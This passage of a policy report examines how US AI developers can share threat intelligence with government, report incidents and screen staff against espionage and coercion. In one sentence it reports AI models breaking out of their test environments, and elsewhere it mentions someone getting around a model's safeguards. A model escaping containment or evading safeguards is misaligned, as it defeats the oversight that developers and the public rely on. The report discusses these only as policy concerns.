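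The administration's most visible project is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, in which government and industry engineers check reported flaws and decide which to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies still have to consider before joining. Gold Eagle may help developers fix flaws in software they use, but it is not designed to warn them that a foreign intelligence service is targeting them.

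CISA's voluntary playbook of January 2025 invites AI companies to share incidents, malicious activity and suspicious behaviour they have seen, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. CISA drew on two exercises with more than 150 participants to write it.

A threat-sharing centre for leading AI developers would find it unusually hard to keep victims anonymous. Removing a victim's name hides it fairly well among thousands of banks, but so few companies train the most capable models that rivals could often guess which one was attacked. The small number also makes a centre less necessary, since a few security chiefs who trust each other can do much of the same work through a secure messaging group.

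All this voluntary sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The act covers hacking better than spying, because its definition of a threat indicator includes tricking a user into helping an attacker but does not clearly include bribing one. The technicians' report about the recruiter therefore might not qualify.

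The law also keeps expiring, so a company's lawyers can reasonably advise against building a permanent sharing programme on it. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it in short steps, most recently to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two gaps between extensions. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, and 35 business associations support that provision, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the Senate failed in July to begin debate on its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, also wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

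### Incident reports

CIRCIA would make some of this voluntary sharing mandatory. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed a September 2026 target for the final version, and sent it for White House review on 1 October. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that CISA has meanwhile expanded its existing reporting form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

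The rule will probably cover large AI developers, but this is not yet certain. AI is not one of the 16 sectors it applies to, but information technology is, and the rule would generally cover any company in a listed sector that is too large to count as a small business. However, Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that CISA may still narrow this definition after complaints from industry and Congress. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants the Department of Homeland Security to ensure that the rule covers AI data centres.

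In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the authorities. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recounts that the company had judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government.

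That judgement may have been correct, but OpenAI was in a poor position to make it, because an intelligence agency may recognise an intruder the company does not. A foreign intelligence service can also hire a criminal or buy what he has stolen. The reporting threshold should therefore depend on what the intruder reached, and the government should work out who he was. CIRCIA's definition of an incident already leaves out the attacker's identity.

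The rule also has to specify which losses count. The intruder took no weights, so a duty to report only stolen weights would not have covered the breach, even though it exposed know-how. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It makes the theft of weights reportable only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Under CIRCIA, whether the forum breach was reportable would depend on whether it caused a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, and a company that wanted to stay quiet could argue that it did not. CISA could remove this doubt by declaring that unauthorised access to weights or unpublished training methods is always substantial.

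Governments also have to choose whether reporting rules should cover failed attacks. CIRCIA's definition requires that an incident "actually jeopardizes" information or a system, which leaves out most near misses. A bribe that a technician refuses would probably not count, and neither would an altered component that an inspector finds before anyone installs it. Reports of both would be very useful to counterintelligence officers, and IAPS wants companies and governments to share near misses as well as breaches. The usual objection to a low threshold, that it gives the agency too many reports to handle, is reasonable for CIRCIA as a whole, which CISA expects to cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The objection is much weaker for a special rule covering a few developers and their data centres.

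The complaint about duplicate reporting is more reasonable. A cleared defence contractor must already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and a publicly traded company must disclose a breach within four days of deciding that investors need to know. Under CIRCIA, one report can count as another if the agencies have an agreement. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

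The Trump administration is also working on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. CNA notes that companies disclosed several such breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, which is a reason to make reporting mandatory. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memorandum against Anthropic, is one of the officials leading the work, so developers may be wary of sending him their most damaging reports.

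### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in 2026 that the president should make AI a separate critical-infrastructure sector. Under a 2001 law, infrastructure is critical if its "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA has suggested four tests for a new sector: its parts perform a common function, disruption would be debilitating, existing rules do not manage the risk, and the sector would benefit from coordination.

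ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* claims that AI passes all four tests. Government, banks, power companies and the armed forces increasingly depend on AI, and most of them use models from a few companies, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. Data centres have also become targets, and in March 2026 Iran struck Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates. ARI also says that a company's defences cover only its own sites, but it depends on electricity and communications from outside them.

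A presidential memorandum proposed by ARI would give AI a lead agency, include it in the national risk plan that goes to the president every two years, identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage, and bring the sector under CIRCIA. The most useful part for threat intelligence is an instruction to the intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI and share the results with industry where the law allows. Developers might not welcome the whole proposal, because it would also let the lead agency coordinate the use of the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

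The strongest objection is that two other industries, space systems and the bioeconomy, asked for the same status and did not get it when President Biden renewed the list of sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. The point about space applies fairly strongly to AI. ARI's definition of the sector includes chip factories, data centres, the cables between them and their on-site power plants, much of which already belongs to the manufacturing, information technology, communications or energy sectors. A new sector could leave a data centre with two lead agencies and make it unclear which one should call it.

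ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space, whereas none has comparable authority over AI, and that the theft of weights and the poisoning of training data have no parallel elsewhere. This answers the bioeconomy precedent well but the overlap less well. ARI also does not address the fact that the legal definition covers systems that stop working, while a stolen model keeps working for its owner. The case for designation is therefore strong for sabotage and weaker for espionage, although a lead agency would presumably deal with both.

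It is also unclear which agency that would be. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ARI wants it to be CISA, although in its written recommendations the group asks only for an agency specific to AI. *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (SC Media, 2026) notes that Commerce and the Treasury already have large roles in AI policy. The president could settle much of this without creating a sector, by naming one agency as the developers' first contact and ordering the intelligence assessments. That would be quicker, but a successor could drop the arrangement more easily.

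In September 2024 Britain designated data centres, which are easy to identify, as critical national infrastructure, but not AI developers as such. The status gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies, but did not by itself require them to meet a security standard. A developer that rents space in a British data centre benefits indirectly, but the designation does not cover its researchers, offices or code.

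### How sharing fails

Warnings often come too late because each agency that handles them has to approve their release. The simplest way to measure the delay is to record when an agency first learned of a threat and when the company heard about it. If companies regularly find intruders before the warnings arrive, the approvals are too slow.

A warning can also lose all its useful detail during declassification. "State actors are targeting the AI industry" is true, but it calls only for precautions that a security chief should already have taken. Officials can ask each recipient what it changed in response to their warnings. If a company usually changes nothing, either the warnings are too vague or it had already taken the right steps, and a short conversation will show which.

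Sharing becomes one-way when companies file reports and hear nothing back, or when an agency gives briefings and never learns what happened next. Companies then stop taking part, so a fall in the number of reports is a bad sign even if nobody has complained. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system had dropped by 93% in two years. Fewer attacks cannot plausibly explain a drop that large.

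The last failure is harder to see from outside. A company's security chief can receive a classified warning but be barred from telling the engineers who could fix the problem, while the agency counts the briefing as a success. An exercise would expose this. An agency would send a realistic but invented warning, and observers would time how long it takes for someone without a clearance to change a setting, lock a door or check a log.

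## Screening staff before they get access

Security clearances let a few employees hear government secrets. A developer also has to decide which of thousands of people to trust with its own secrets, from researchers who can copy model weights to technicians who replace failed accelerators. It can do much of this screening itself, but it cannot see the records most likely to reveal a tie to a foreign intelligence service, and the law limits what it may ask.

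### The steps

The company starts by ranking posts according to the harm their holders could do. Seniority is a poor guide, because a night cleaner in a server hall has more chance to plant a device than most vice-presidents. A better test comes from an American rule on nuclear material, reproduced by FindLaw, which requires companies to list every job whose holder could steal material or commit sabotage alone, with an accomplice who lacks authorisation, or by directing or coercing somebody else. The last part covers managers who never touch the asset but could order an engineer to copy it. Federal agencies rank their own posts similarly. The *Position Designation System* (2017), from the government's personnel office (OPM), takes into account any duty through which someone could do material harm to national security, even if that person never sees classified information.

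The ranking determines how deep the checks go. For someone who works only on the company's public website, confirming her identity and past jobs may be enough. For someone who can move model weights, the company will also want to look at her finances and talk to people who know her. Deep checks on everyone would be expensive and slow, and would flag a lot of innocent people.

The company then explains what it will check, who will see the results and how long it will keep them, and the candidate gives her consent. Investigators should confirm her identity first, because every other check depends on it. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, reported that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a clean background check. The check came back clean because he had stolen a real American's identity. Meeting him in person and examining his documents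 would have made the fraud much harder.

Next, investigators compare the candidate's account of her life with court, credit, employment and education records, and speak to referees. Candidates name people who like them, so a careful investigator asks each referee who else to speak to. Large debts do not prove anything, but a candidate who hides them is usually more of a worry than one who admits to them, because a blackmailer can use the secret.

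Somebody other than the hiring manager should decide who gets access, since the manager wants to fill the post. Besides granting or refusing access, the company can offer narrower access, have a colleague accompany the person, or check again in six months. Anyone it refuses should be able to see the information behind the decision, correct mistakes, and ask someone who was not involved to review it. The company should repeat the checks at intervals and whenever a person moves to a more sensitive post.

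Contractors need the same checks, which are harder to arrange because the developer does not employ them. A technician in a rented data centre may work for a maintenance firm that the operator hired. The developer can write the required checks into its contract with the operator, insist that they apply to subcontractors, and ask for a current list of everyone with access. Cleaners and delivery drivers change jobs often, so escorting them may be cheaper than screening them. Technicians are harder to escort, because the escort has to understand the work well enough to notice if a technician connects the wrong device.

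### Three American models and a British one

In the United States, screening for a government clearance, screening for access to nuclear power plants and purely private screening all follow roughly these steps. They differ mainly in who can see which records and who decides. British vetting resembles an American clearance but involves the employer more at the start.

| | US security clearance | US nuclear-plant access | Private screening | UK national security vetting |
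|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | The plant's operator, with an FBI search | The employer or a commercial screening firm | The employer first, then UK Security Vetting, a government body |
| Records | Criminal, credit, employment, immigration and intelligence records, plus interviews | FBI criminal record, credit, past employers, referees and a psychological assessment | Court records, credit, past employers, referees and the candidate's own answers | Criminal record, credit and MI5 files, plus interviews at the highest level |
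| Who decides | The government | The operator | The employer | The government |
| Time | On average 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret | Probably weeks | Days to several weeks | In 2023, targets of 25 days for a Security Check and 95 for Developed Vetting |
| Who pays | The government pays for the investigation; the employer bears the cost of waiting | The operator | The employer: under $100 for a basic check, thousands for a deep one | The state does the vetting; the sponsor may pay a fee |
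| Appeal | For contractors, a hearing before an administrative judge, then an appeal board | A review by independent managers inside the company | Usually only a right to dispute errors in a commercial report | Internal appeal, then an independent panel, but not for job applicants |

### US clearances: the deepest check and the longest wait

A security clearance investigation draws on more records than any other American background check, but AI developers can request one only for staff who need to see classified information. An engineer who guards commercially valuable model weights does not qualify unless the government classifies something she works with or Congress creates a new reason to vet her.

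Vetting also takes a long time. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, an average Top Secret case for a company's employee takes 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret case takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave shorter times of 227 and 156 days, but those covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. The underlying data is also not very reliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruitment firm's guide, government auditors found 86% of agencies' figures on vetting times to be inaccurate.

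DCSA hopes to speed up background checks by having AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a human (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But deciding whether to grant clearance now takes longer than the investigation, so even an instant investigation would cut the wait by less than half.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people whom the government vets start work on a preliminary decision, before their investigation is finished. That decision relies on a form that discloses no problems, fingerprints and a few of the checks most likely to reveal concerns. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies supplied data. A developer could similarly let a new researcher work on public code and small models while investigators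 finish.

Temporary access can become permanent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* describes a White House aide who reportedly worked for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. The president had authorised temporary clearances for incoming staff for only up to six months. If temporary access ends automatically on a fixed date, someone has to decide to extend it.

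### Nuclear plants: the company decides, with FBI records

Nuclear power plants are a closer precedent for AI developers, because they are mostly private sites where an insider could do enormous harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) covers everyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort, as well as people who could affect safety or security remotely by computer. Covering remote access would also suit engineers who control a cluster of AI chips from elsewhere.

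The plant's operator obtains the person's consent, confirms her identity and looks into her past jobs, credit and reputation. A psychologist assesses her. The operator sends her fingerprints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which forwards them to the FBI, and the operator receives any criminal record, as the NRC's *Licensee Criminal History Records Checks & Firearms Background Check Information* explains. The operator's reviewing official then decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable enough. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and the operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for the most critical jobs.

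The rules also protect the person being screened. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, a company must let her see and correct her FBI record before it makes a final decision to deny her access. It may not deny her access solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal.

Someone also has to vet the official who reviews background checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) ordered Blue Energy, a company planning a reactor, to nominate an official to judge the results of FBI checks on people seeking access to sensitive security information. The NRC itself vets the nominee, who then decides who else gets access. This takes little government effort, and an agency could use almost the same process for AI developers.

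But FBI criminal records are much more useful for identifying violent or dishonest people than for identifying spies. A foreign intelligence service will avoid placing someone with convictions, and an employee it recruits later may never have broken the law. The nuclear model therefore gives a company better records than private screening does, but it does not solve the most important problem in screening against a state, which is identifying spies.

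### Britain: company screening, then state vetting

British vetting comes closer to closing this gap, because it includes a search of MI5's files. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a government guide for contractors, sets standards for screening before vetting and for personnel security afterwards. The company first confirms the candidate's identity, work history and recent convictions. For a Security Check, the state then checks their full criminal record, credit history and MI5 records. Developed Vetting, the level for frequent access to top secret material, adds a long interview, a closer look at their finances and conversations with referees.

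A British employer learns the result of a vetting check but does not see the MI5 file, so MI5 can contribute without exposing its sources. However, a refused candidate may be unable to answer the evidence against them. In Britain's civil nuclear industry, the regulator makes the vetting decision, while American nuclear rules leave it to the company.

Britain has had delays too. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported that UK Security Vetting was missing its targets for Developed Vetting. Performance may well have changed since.

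### The five levels in the SL5 draft

A developer that cannot get government clearances for its staff can set up its own version of the clearance system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes one for companies that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Each post would get a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and the systems that guard them. The company would review these levels every year and whenever a post changes significantly.

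| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access; a detailed disclosure form and baseline checks; a confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring; rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement as SenL-1, for more sensitive access |
| SenL-3 | Adds a duty to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and her referees, notice of travel, and acceptance that critical actions need two people's approval |
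| SenL-5 | For custodians of model weights; adds special procedures and restrictions after leaving the company; rescreening every 13 months |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form that applicants for US clearances complete. That is a lot to ask of staff at the lowest level. The rescreening is also demanding, because a company with 5,000 employees, all at SenL-1, would have to rescreen more than 3,300 of them a year.

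The strictest rule covers the secure areas that the draft calls Red Zones, which only SenL-5 holders may enter unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. This is sensible for technicians working around accelerators but fits research less well, because the draft also puts every place from which someone can use the protected network inside a Red Zone. A SenL-4 researcher would apparently need an escort to sit at her own desk. A company would have to either put most of its researchers through the deepest checks or have its weight custodians escort them, so a later version will probably need to separate research workspaces from rooms that hold accelerators.

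Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, but doubt that it is enough. The form copies the government's questions, but the company can check the answers only against sources it can legally access. If an applicant conceals a meeting with a foreign official, for example, the government might find out from an immigration file or an intercepted call, which the company cannot see. The attackers SL5 is meant to stop also have the time and money to prepare a candidate with a clean record.

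The draft therefore limits what any one person can do, for example by requiring two people to approve operations on weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. It also lists three ways to involve the government: putting some of the work under classified contracts, sharing information with companies, and passing a new law. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be sufficient.

### What the law forbids, and what a new law could change

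American employers may investigate their staff quite thoroughly, as long as they follow the right procedure. Stricter limits apply to a few kinds of records and tests, and several of these limits come from state rather than federal law.

| Check | Limits on a private employer | What new authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal records | Generally closed unless a law grants access | Let developers submit fingerprints through an agency, as nuclear plants do |
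| Reports from screening firms | The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires separate written notice, written permission and a copy of the report before a refusal | Allow older records for sensitive posts, while keeping the right to see and correct the report |
| Criminal history | In California, employers must usually wait until they have made a conditional offer, and screening reports generally cover only seven years | Exempt named posts, or make the check compulsory |
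| Lie detector tests | Federal law forbids most private employers to request them | Permit them, though the evidence for them is weak |
| Medical and psychological questions | The Americans with Disabilities Act bars them before a job offer and restricts them afterwards | Authorise an assessment for the most sensitive posts, as at nuclear plants |
| Intelligence and immigration files | Closed to employers | Let an agency search them and tell the company only the result |

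Legal limits on background checks sometimes hinder sensible screening. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally stops screening firms from reporting arrests more than seven years old, except for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. Federal law can therefore let an employer learn more about a researcher's past than about a cleaner's, even if both can enter the same room. State law may be stricter for both.

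Government authority can also widen an employer's legal power to turn people away, even when it gives the employer no new records to check. Title VII, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, allows an employer to reject someone who has not met the requirements of a national security programme that covers the post. A statute or an executive order must have created the programme, so a developer's own programme does not qualify, however closely it copies the government's. Asking about nationality or foreign ties raises separate legal problems.

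A developer's offices abroad follow different screening rules. A British employer that requests a basic criminal record check for an ordinary post will not see old convictions that the law treats as spent, though official vetting takes them into account. The same developer may know different things about a researcher in London and her colleague in San Francisco. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to make screening equivalent across countries.

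Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency on designing checks for AI staff that don't slow hiring too much. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress extended fingerprint checks to more kinds of nuclear facility, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then wrote the detailed rule. An AI law modelled on this could name a small number of posts, give their employers access to FBI records and add a counterintelligence search. An agency would report the result of that search without giving the reasons.

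A proper appeal would matter even more in AI than in the nuclear industry, because there are so few leading developers to work for that one secret warning from the government could end a researcher's career in the field. An agency could give the full evidence to an independent reviewer with a security clearance, who could overturn the warning even if the researcher never saw all the evidence.

### A flag is usually wrong

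Very few employees are spies, and better records would not change that. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are spies for a foreign state, and it runs a check that flags 80% of the spies and 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the check is probably better than any real one.

The check flags 4 of the 5 insiders and misses one. It also flags 5% of the other 4,995 people, which is about 250. Only 4 of the about 254 people flagged, or 1.6%, are insiders. A flag therefore raises the chance that an employee is an insider from 0.1% to 1.6%, but about 98% of the people flagged are innocent.

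If the company dismissed everyone who was flagged, it would lose about 5% of its staff, nearly all of them wrongly, and many of the rest would start looking for other jobs. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. An investigator might find that a surprising deposit came from selling a house. During the investigation, the company can hold back new access to weights without accusing anyone.

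A second check on the people flagged by the first helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If both checks rely on the same credit record, the second will mostly repeat the first's mistakes. A second check that uses different evidence and is as accurate as the first flags about 3 of the 4 insiders and 12 or 13 of the 250 innocent people. About one in five of the remaining suspects is then an insider, which justifies a serious investigation. However, the two checks together miss roughly 2 of the original 5 insiders.

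Ranking posts carefully also reduces the number of false alarms. If only 200 people can reach the weights, the first check will flag about 10 innocent people, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. This is a good reason to limit how many people have access before buying a more intrusive check.

The US government has a similar problem on a much larger scale, because it now continuously checks cleared staff against automated records. Performance Accountability Council figures show that the number of alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, which added to the overall backlog. According to ClearanceJobs, employers complain that an open alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract and that nobody can tell them when the agency will resolve it. Any government that offers developers a checking service should hire enough people to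 follow up the alerts.

### Does screening predict espionage?

Nobody has a good direct measure of how well screening works, because a government cannot count the spies it has never caught or find out whether the people it refused would have spied. Known cases are also rare. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for a Pentagon research centre listed 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. More than four million Americans now hold clearances, according to testimony in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Even if investigators miss most spies, the proportion of spies among clearance holders is probably far below the one in a thousand used in the invented example, so a check would produce even more false flags for each spy it found.

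Most Americans caught spying had passed a government background investigation. This does not show that screening fails, because people without a clearance have fewer secrets to sell, and nobody knows how many would-be spies screening turned away or deterred. But research on known cases suggests that few joined the government in order to spy and that most decided to later, often because of money trouble, resentment or a personal crisis. Even a perfect check at hiring would have found no intention to spy in most of them.

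The evidence on lie detectors, or polygraphs, is clearer. In 2003 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test set to catch 8 of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 innocent people. If the test were set to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would miss 8 of the spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening staff.

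Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two polygraph tests during that time. He also paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than he could afford on his salary, and the CIA was slow to investigate where the money came from. An ordinary financial check, followed up promptly, would probably have done more to stop him than a deeper investigation when he joined in the 1960s.

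## Employing foreign nationals and protecting them from coercion

A financial check might have stopped Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, but it would not reveal a threat to an employee's family. A researcher whose parents live under an authoritarian government may have no debts and no grudge, yet officials there can threaten to take her father's job or the family's flat unless she passes on what she knows. American AI developers employ many people with relatives in such countries, especially China, and would struggle to replace them.

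### How many researchers come from abroad

Developers do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so public statistics mostly describe groups that only partly overlap with them. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, cite CSET's finding that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure is more than three years old and includes Americans who studied abroad. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates American universities awarded over the last decade, though some of those graduates will have left the country.

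Figures for Chinese researchers often come from one source, the Global AI Talent Tracker, which counts authors at leading AI conferences. Khawam and Schnabel use it to report that 38% of authors in 2024 took their first degree in China, and Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* uses it to give 47% for the top researchers of 2022. Neither number measures staff at American companies. Brookings points out that the tracker also assigns people to the country of their first degree, so a student who grew up in China and took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American.

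There is less evidence from inside companies. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These 11 prominent hires are not a representative sample, but most leading researchers in the United States probably do have a foreign background. Nobody outside the companies knows how many are Chinese citizens, or how many of those have access to anything sensitive. A government planning to help with vetting could ask developers for these numbers in confidence.

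### Gladstone's case for intensive scrutiny

The harshest account of the problem is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security. Harris and Harris spoke to more than 100 specialists, including researchers at leading developers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that China's government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, partly by putting pressure on people through their families. Their sources describe pressure that starts with a relative's healthcare or career and can escalate to confiscating property or imprisoning relatives.

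Most of the people they quote are anonymous, and the support for their claims varies a lot.

| Gladstone's claim | Evidence it gives | Support elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Well over half of researchers at leading developers are foreign-born, and many are Chinese nationals | One unnamed senior researcher | CSET's figure fits the first part; no public figure covers the second |
| China presses people abroad through relatives | Unnamed intelligence professionals | US criminal charges describe the same method, but not against AI researchers |
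| Chinese students at Berkeley had to check in with their government at set times | An unnamed former official, retelling what a dormitory adviser had told counterintelligence staff | None given |
| China obtained unpublished Google research | An unnamed former official, citing non-public cases | A former Google engineer did steal AI trade secrets, but that is a separate public case |
| China has penetrated all the leading developers | An unnamed former defence official and the authors' own judgement | No public evidence covers every developer |

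Former intelligence officers often have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers then cannot tell whether they knew of separate cases or had all heard the same story.

The public evidence on coercion is narrower and more solid. *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), a speech by the Justice Department's then head of national security, described charges against nine people over Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force certain people to return to China. Prosecutors alleged that its agents threatened one man's daughter on social media and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer if he stayed. If the charges are true, Chinese officials were willing to use relatives against people living in America, though their aim was to make those people return, not to obtain a company's secrets.

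Harris and Harris want a government-backed project to ask people detailed questions about where their relatives live and where they have travelled, and then to monitor staff and their communications continuously. Staff might have to hand over personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris admit that these measures would slow research and frustrate researchers. They suggest greatly expanding Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps national laboratories hire foreigners, and do not propose excluding foreigners from the project. They also say that legal tools exist for dealing with researchers who fail the checks, but they black out the details, so readers cannot judge whether those tools are fair or lawful.

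In January 2026 eleven US senators went further and asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, as New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports. They argued that vetting can never be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. Vetting indeed cannot rule out pressure that begins after the check. But Gladstone's sources say that China also pressures American citizens of Chinese origin, and a ban based on citizenship would not cover them.

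### When a conversation counts as an export

American law already treats some foreign staff differently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting someone inspect an item that reveals the technology can count as a release, and so can talking about it, so a conversation with a Chinese citizen in San Francisco can be an export to China.

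Under the US deemed export rule, a company needs a licence to show technology to a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to that employee's country. Published research falls outside the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* also explain that the rule doesn't control whom a company hires, only what it shows its staff.

Each application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) ask for that person's passport, visa and work permit, a résumé that explains any gaps, and a precise account of what technology they will see and where. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if the company accepts the licence conditions and the bureau finds no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people. The conditions normally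 include a yearly report on the employee's job and immigration status, and the employee's written promise not to pass the technology on without permission.

The company must also submit a technology control plan, which describes how it will keep controlled technology from staff who have no licence to see it. The bureau looks for six elements:

- commitment from management;
- physical security;
- information security;
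- screening of staff;
- training;
- regular checks by the company on its own performance.

An AI developer would have to adapt the information security part. Most companies log who opened which file, but an internal model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging staff prompts and the model's outputs. Their example is a test of the model for dangerous biological or cyber knowledge, which could reveal controlled information to whoever runs the test.

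Deemed-export rules are a poor guide to who is vulnerable to coercion. They exempt green-card holders (permanent US residents) and classify everyone else by their latest citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher from China who becomes a British citizen normally counts as British, even if her parents still live in Shanghai.

It is also unclear how far the rules apply within AI companies. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, expressly covered deemed exports. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for all of them, and its own foreign employees lost access too.

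Anthropic believed the government had acted because somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the company's foreign staff were affected by a dispute that had nothing to do with them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted these staff from the controls on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5. It also says that treating access to a model as an export is a novel use of the law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out the next day that the letter did little to settle what counts as an export when a model stays on American servers. Commerce dropped the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but Khawam and Schnabel warn that it could take similar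 action against future models from any developer.

### Judging contacts instead of nationality

Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish clear rules for such cases, based on a person's access, contacts and conduct. One of their models is section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports. It lets approved foreign companies share unclassified American defence technology with employees who hold another country's nationality, if those employees have a security clearance from the host government, or pass the company's own screening and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The section does not apply to American employers.

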